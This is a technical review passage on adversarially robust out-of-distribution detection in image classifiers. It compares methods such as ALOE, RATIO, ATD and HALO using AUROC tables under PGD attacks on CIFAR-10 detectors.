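Croce and colleagues tested how well confidence separates CIFAR-10 images from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs in the ℓ∞-robust networks in RobustBench, using CIFAR-100, SVHN and a collection of textures as OOD data. Various robust networks had a lower AUROC than a standard network. Extra training data can improve OOD detection in standard networks, but it brought no similar improvement in robust ones. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks generally detected OOD inputs about as well as standard networks.

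Croce and colleagues plot these AUROCs without giving the numbers, but other work gives an idea of their size. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained DenseNets with a very small ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 and averaged the AUROC of confidence over six OOD datasets. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the average from 0.916 to 0.872. On CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs, it made almost no difference (0.719 against 0.718, and 0.985 against 0.987).

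At the usual budget of 8/255, the AUROC is much lower. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, 2022) measured 0.735 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and 0.603 for a CIFAR-100 one, averaged over eight OOD datasets. The test data and architectures differ from Chen's, so the budget may not account for the whole gap.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) isolates the effect of the budget by comparing eight ImageNet ResNet-50s trained against ℓ2 attacks of different strengths. Small budgets hardly affected detection. At ε = 1, the error of detection by confidence was 15.3 points higher than the standard network's error of about 32%. A budget of 1 spread evenly over all the values of a 224 × 224 image changes each value by only about two thirds of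 a colour step, while the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 changes each by more than two steps.

These results are consistent with the finding that ℓ2-robust CIFAR-10 networks detect OOD inputs about as well as standard ones, because Zhu and colleagues measured something broader than AUROC. They set the threshold to keep 99% of the training images that the network labels correctly, then counted both rejected correct predictions and accepted wrong ones as errors. Only four of their eight test sets consist of new classes, on which every prediction is wrong. The other four contain ImageNet classes, some in corrupted or stylised versions. If adversarial training lowers accuracy, it can raise the error on these four sets even if detection of new classes is unchanged.

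### Why the gap narrows

Adversarially trained networks are usually underconfident on clean familiar images, and this alone can make OOD inputs harder to detect. Suppose a network has only two confidence levels, 0.95 and 0.60, and assigns 0.95 to 80% of familiar images and 30% of OOD inputs. If adversarial training lowers the share for familiar images to 50% and changes nothing on OOD inputs, confidence separates the two groups less well.

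| | Familiar images, mean confidence | OOD inputs, mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.880 | 0.705 | 0.75 |
| After | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.60 |

The network is no more confident on OOD inputs than before, but it is worse at distinguishing them from familiar images. Lower confidence does not always hurt detection. If adversarial training had lowered every confidence of 0.95 to 0.75 and every confidence of 0.60 to 0.45, the difference between the means would have shrunk from 0.175 to 0.15, but the AUROC would have stayed at 0.75. Detection suffers only if confidence falls more on familiar images than on OOD inputs, or falls unevenly within either group.

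Zhu's measure is affected more directly, because it sets the threshold from the network's confidence on familiar images. If 1% of the correctly classified training images have a confidence below 0.50 in a standard network and below 0.25 in a robust one, the threshold drops from 0.50 to 0.25. The robust network then accepts every OOD input whose confidence is between 0.25 and 0.50.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, and less accurate classifiers tend to be worse at detecting OOD inputs. Zhu and colleagues found this across networks of different sizes, with some exceptions, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar result. Accuracy and OOD detection are related partly because AUROC counts all in-distribution images equally, including those the classifier gets wrong. If every correct prediction has higher confidence than every OOD input, and mistakes are ranked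 like OOD inputs, the AUROC is the accuracy plus half the error rate, or 0.975 for a network with 95% accuracy and 0.925 for one with 85%.

This part of the loss is arguably harmless, because a user would want the classifier to reject its own mistakes. Zhu and colleagues criticise the usual evaluation for this reason. They tested a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images, and confidence accepted 27.5 percentage points more OOD inputs than GradNorm, a score based on gradients. When they counted only correctly classified images as familiar, confidence accepted 16.6 points fewer than GradNorm. Robust networks make more mistakes on clean images and are less confident in them, so the usual evaluation probably exaggerates how much adversarial training harms detection.

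### Attacks on detectors

An attacker can try to make an OOD input look familiar or a familiar image look like an OOD input. Chen and colleagues attack confidence-based detectors with ten steps of PGD. For an OOD input, the attack minimises the entropy of the output, which usually raises the confidence. For a familiar image, it minimises the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution, which lowers the confidence. In their self-driving example, the first attack makes the car mistake a mailbox for a stop sign, and the second makes it ignore a real stop sign.

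Even when limited to changes of one colour step, these attacks reversed the ranking. The AUROC of a standard CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.916 to 0.103. The AUROC of outlier exposure, which trains a network to give uniform outputs on a large set of unrelated images, fell from 0.985 to 0.251. Reversing the detector would not help, because it would then rank unperturbed inputs in the wrong order.

Attacking both familiar and OOD inputs harms OOD detection much more than attacking only one kind. Suppose a familiar image has a confidence of 0.95, which an attacker can lower to 0.60, and an OOD input has a confidence of 0.40, which the attacker can raise to 0.70. The familiar image still has the higher confidence after either attack alone, but the OOD input does after both. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe attacking both as effectively doubling the perturbation budget.

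They tested earlier defences by attacking the detector itself with a budget of 8/255. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset. All methods except the last use confidence as the score. HAT is a variant of TRADES that aims for higher clean accuracy, and OSAD adds denoising layers and an auto-encoder to adversarial training. ALOE and the discriminator are described below.

| Method | No attack | Familiar images attacked | OOD inputs attacked | Both attacked |
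|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no defence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| HAT | 0.770 | 0.560 | 0.548 | 0.325 |
| OSAD | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.407 | 0.154 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| Adversarially trained discriminator | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all earlier defences do worse than random guessing at detecting out-of-distribution inputs under attack. On CIFAR-10, every earlier defence does worse than chance when the attacker changes both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, whichever detection score is used. When the attacker changes only one kind, several defences do better than chance, with AUROCs of up to 0.66.

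Earlier evaluations were more optimistic partly because some did not target the detector. OSAD's original evaluation used perturbations that change the predicted label. The AUROC of OSAD was 0.813 under such an attack, compared with 0.544 under an attack on the detector. Other defences had been tested only with very small perturbation budgets or only with attacks on OOD inputs.

The combined attack is a demanding test, but it does not match how most detectors would work in practice. An operator would usually set the threshold once, on clean familiar images, so an attacker who wants the system to accept a strange input would only have to perturb that input. For that attack, the column with attacked OOD inputs is the most relevant. The column with attacked familiar images matters if the attacker wants to cause many false alarms.

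### ALOE and RATIO

Plain adversarial training never shows the network an OOD input, so it has no direct reason to keep its output stable around one. ALOE, the method of Chen and colleagues, adds attacked outliers to the training data. Its loss has two parts:

max over δ of CE(p(x + δ), y) + λ · max over δ of CE(p(x′ + δ), u)

Here x is a familiar image with label y, x′ is an outlier, and u is the uniform distribution over the K classes. The first part is ordinary adversarial training. In the second, the attack makes the network as confident as possible about the outlier, and the weight update then lowers that confidence. With ten classes, the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution is 2.30 when the output is uniform and 4.06 when one class has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally.

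Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.5 and took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset of web images, after removing those also in CIFAR. The table shows AUROCs for confidence, averaged over six OOD datasets. The attack changes both in-distribution and OOD inputs by up to 1/255, the budget used in training.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
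|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.719 | 0.024 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Adversarial, no outliers | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.718 | 0.413 |
| Adversarial, clean outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 | 0.846 | 0.538 |
| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.612 |

Training with outliers accounts for most of the gain on clean inputs, whether or not an attack perturbs the outliers. On attacked inputs, adversarial training on in-distribution images already helps a lot, and using attacked rather than clean outliers adds 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

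An AUROC of 0.913 may still be too low for practical use. At the threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images, ALOE accepted 5% of the OOD inputs without an attack and 54% with one. The 54% would be lower with a fixed threshold, because the attack also lowers the confidence of familiar images, which lowers the threshold needed to keep 95% of them.

Combining ALOE with ODIN reduced the 54% to 42%. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature, here 1,000, which can change how images rank by confidence. It also slightly alters each input to raise its confidence before scoring it.

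Chen and colleagues also checked whether OOD detectors catch ordinary adversarial examples, which are familiar images altered to change the predicted label. At the threshold that rejects 5% of clean familiar images, a standard CIFAR-10 network rejected 11% of the adversarial examples and ALOE rejected 9%. They consider these low rates correct, since a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. An OOD detector is therefore not a substitute for a method that rejects adversarial examples, at least for perturbations this small.

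In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) proposed RATIO, which is the same objective with ℓ2 perturbations. In the RobustBench comparison, their network detected OOD inputs better than the standard networks, whereas the other ℓ2-robust networks were only about as good as the standard ones. This suggests that the improvement comes from the outlier term rather than from robustness to ℓ2 attacks.

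### Why robust classification is not enough

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show that the two parts of such a loss have different effects. Two squares near the centre contain the points of classes 0 and 1, and two more, at the upper left and lower right, contain outliers. An attacker can move each point by up to ε in each coordinate, so attacked points can land in a border around each square. The squares are far enough apart for a classifier to label every attacked point correctly and detect every attacked outlier.

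Four small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, were trained on 1,000 random points. All four learned from clean outliers with uniform labels. Three also had a TRADES penalty, which keeps the output stable under attack, on inliers, outliers or both. A point counts as an outlier if the network's confidence on it is below 0.9.

| Penalty on attacked points | Clean points | Attacked familiar points | Attacked outliers |
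|---|---|---|---|
| None | All correct | Some wrong | Some missed |
| Familiar points only | All correct | All correct | Some missed |
| Outliers only | All correct | Some wrong | All detected |
| Both | All correct | All correct | All detected |

The second row matters most. A penalty on in-distribution points keeps the output constant around their squares but does not constrain it at the borders of the outlier squares. The network can change from a uniform output to a confident one within a short distance there, so an attacked outlier can cross into the confident region. Even training on clean outliers does not prevent this.

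The same pattern appears in real networks trained on attacks against only one kind of image. ATOM adds an extra class for outliers and trains on attacked outliers, but leaves in-distribution images unperturbed. In tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.983 without an attack, 0.447 when the OOD inputs were attacked, and only 0.156 when the in-distribution images were attacked.

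The separation is less clean on real images than in the plane. On CIFAR-10, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that a network trained with ordinary TRADES, without outliers, resisted attacks on OOD inputs about as well as ALOE (0.605 against 0.590). Adversarial training on photographs probably makes a network smoother on other photographs too, because they share edges, colours and shapes. The squares in the plane share no features that could transfer robustness from one to another.

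### A separate discriminator

Azizmalayeri and colleagues avoid using the classifier's confidence for detection. Their adversarially trained discriminator (ATD) is a second network whose only task is to tell familiar images from everything else. It consists of three parts:

1. A robust classifier, trained beforehand with HAT and stripped of its last layer, turns each image into a list of features f(x).
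2. A generator G turns random noise z into artificial features that resemble those of familiar images.
3. The discriminator D takes features from either source and outputs a value between 0 and 1, which should be high for familiar images.

The discriminator maximises

E[log D(f(x + δ))] + α · E[log(1 − D(f(x′ + δ)))] + (1 − α) · E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

with α = 0.5. The attack chooses δ to lower D on the familiar images x and to raise it on the real outliers x′. The generator tries to make D high on its own output, so it keeps supplying outliers close to the familiar data. A collection of real outliers can never cover all the kinds of input that might occur, and the generator is meant to fill the gaps. It produces features instead of images because the lower dimension makes its task easier.

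Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not attack generated features during training. They argue that the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator, so its output resembles the result of an attack. In their two-dimensional example, attacking the generated points did not make outlier detection more robust, perhaps because these points change from epoch to epoch. Attacking only the real outliers pulled the boundary closer to the familiar points and made those easier to attack. Robustness on outliers and robustness on familiar points can therefore conflict, and α sets the balance between them.

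Most of the robustness comes from the feature extractor. With a standard extractor, the AUROC under the combined attack was 0.029. With a robust extractor and ordinary training of the discriminator, it rose to 0.511. Training the discriminator adversarially raised it further to 0.693 and barely changed the clean AUROC, which went from 0.947 to 0.943.

### HALO

HALO returns to a single network and extends TRADES to detection. Lyons Keenan and colleagues apply the TRADES split of robust error to a detector that flags an input when the entropy of the softmax output exceeds a threshold. The entropy H(p) is linked to the uniform distribution u by

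KL(p ‖ u) = ln K − H(p)

so making the network unsure about an outlier is the same as moving its output towards uniform. The loss for a familiar image x is

CE(p(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) + γ · CE(p(x̃), ỹ)

and the loss for an outlier x′ is

KL(p(x′) ‖ u) + β · max over δ of KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x′ + δ))

The outlier loss has weight η = 2, and the other settings are β = 3 and γ = 0.5. The penalty on attacked outliers is stricter than detection requires. For example, outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same entropy, so the detector would treat them alike, but the divergence between them is large.

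ALOE trains only on attacked versions of familiar images and outliers. HALO trains on the clean versions and separately penalises how much an attack can change the output. Training leads to confident outputs on familiar images and nearly uniform outputs on outliers, so the perturbation that changes the output most lowers the network's confidence on a familiar image and raises it on an outlier.

The last term for familiar images is the helper loss from HAT. It doubles the perturbation δ to get x̃ = x + 2δ and labels this image with the class that a standard network predicts for x + δ. Ordinary adversarial training tends to push the decision boundary further from the images than the budget requires, which lowers accuracy. The helper images discourage this. Because accuracy and detection usually rise together, Lyons Keenan and colleagues expected the term to improve detection too.

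They retrained six other methods under similar conditions, with ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and a training perturbation budget of 8/255. The test-time attack takes 40 steps with the same budget. The table shows AUROCs averaged over CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, SVHN, textures, photographs of places, and MNIST.

| Method | No attack | Familiar images attacked | OOD inputs attacked | Both attacked |
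|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| TRADES | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| ALOE | 0.765 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.359 |
| OSAD | 0.791 | 0.572 | 0.622 | 0.396 |
| ATD | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

HALO has the best average under every attack. Without an attack, it is the best of the methods that train on attacked familiar images, but its AUROC is 0.055 lower than that of outlier exposure, which has no resistance to attack.

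The weights η and β give some control over the balance between these goals. A larger η improved detection in every setting and slightly lowered classification accuracy. Raising β from 3 to 6 improved detection under the combined attack but worsened it when the attacker changed only one kind of input, probably because the clean AUROC had fallen. An operator with a fixed threshold would therefore prefer β = 3.

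### How far the results carry over

ATD had an AUROC of 0.693 under the combined attack in its developers' tests but 0.489 in the HALO comparison, although the developers used more attack steps (100 versus 40). The choice of OOD datasets is a likely reason for the gap. In the HALO comparison, ATD scored 0.955 on MNIST and between 0.35 and 0.46 on the other five datasets. Without MNIST, its average drops to 0.396, below the 0.486 of TRADES. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that the generator-based training overfits to such simple images. However, the developers also included MNIST in their average, and they trained on different outliers, so the gap has more than one possible cause.

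TRADES shows the opposite pattern on MNIST, where its clean AUROC was 0.516, close to chance. On the other five datasets it ranged from 0.717 to 0.801. Handwritten digits look nothing like the CIFAR-10 classes, and a person would find them the easiest of the six datasets to reject. The theorem on ReLU networks does not predict this result, but the theorem and the result are both reasons not to assume that the inputs least like the training data are the easiest to detect.

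CIFAR-100 is difficult because its images resemble those of CIFAR-10. HALO's AUROC on it was 0.834 without an attack, 0.675 with attacked OOD inputs and 0.489 under the combined attack, slightly worse than chance. On textures, it scored 0.961, 0.874 and 0.706. An average over OOD datasets therefore gives little idea of how a detector would do on a particular kind of input.

HALO's AUROCs under attack may also be somewhat too high. The attack targets output entropy, but the detector uses a related score, GEN, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose because it reacts more strongly to small deviations. The perturbation that changes entropy most may not be the one that changes GEN most. They also tested transferred attacks, but these are usually weaker than a direct attack on the score. All of these AUROCs could fall under a better attack, unlike the certified limits on confidence that Bitterwolf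 and colleagues compute.
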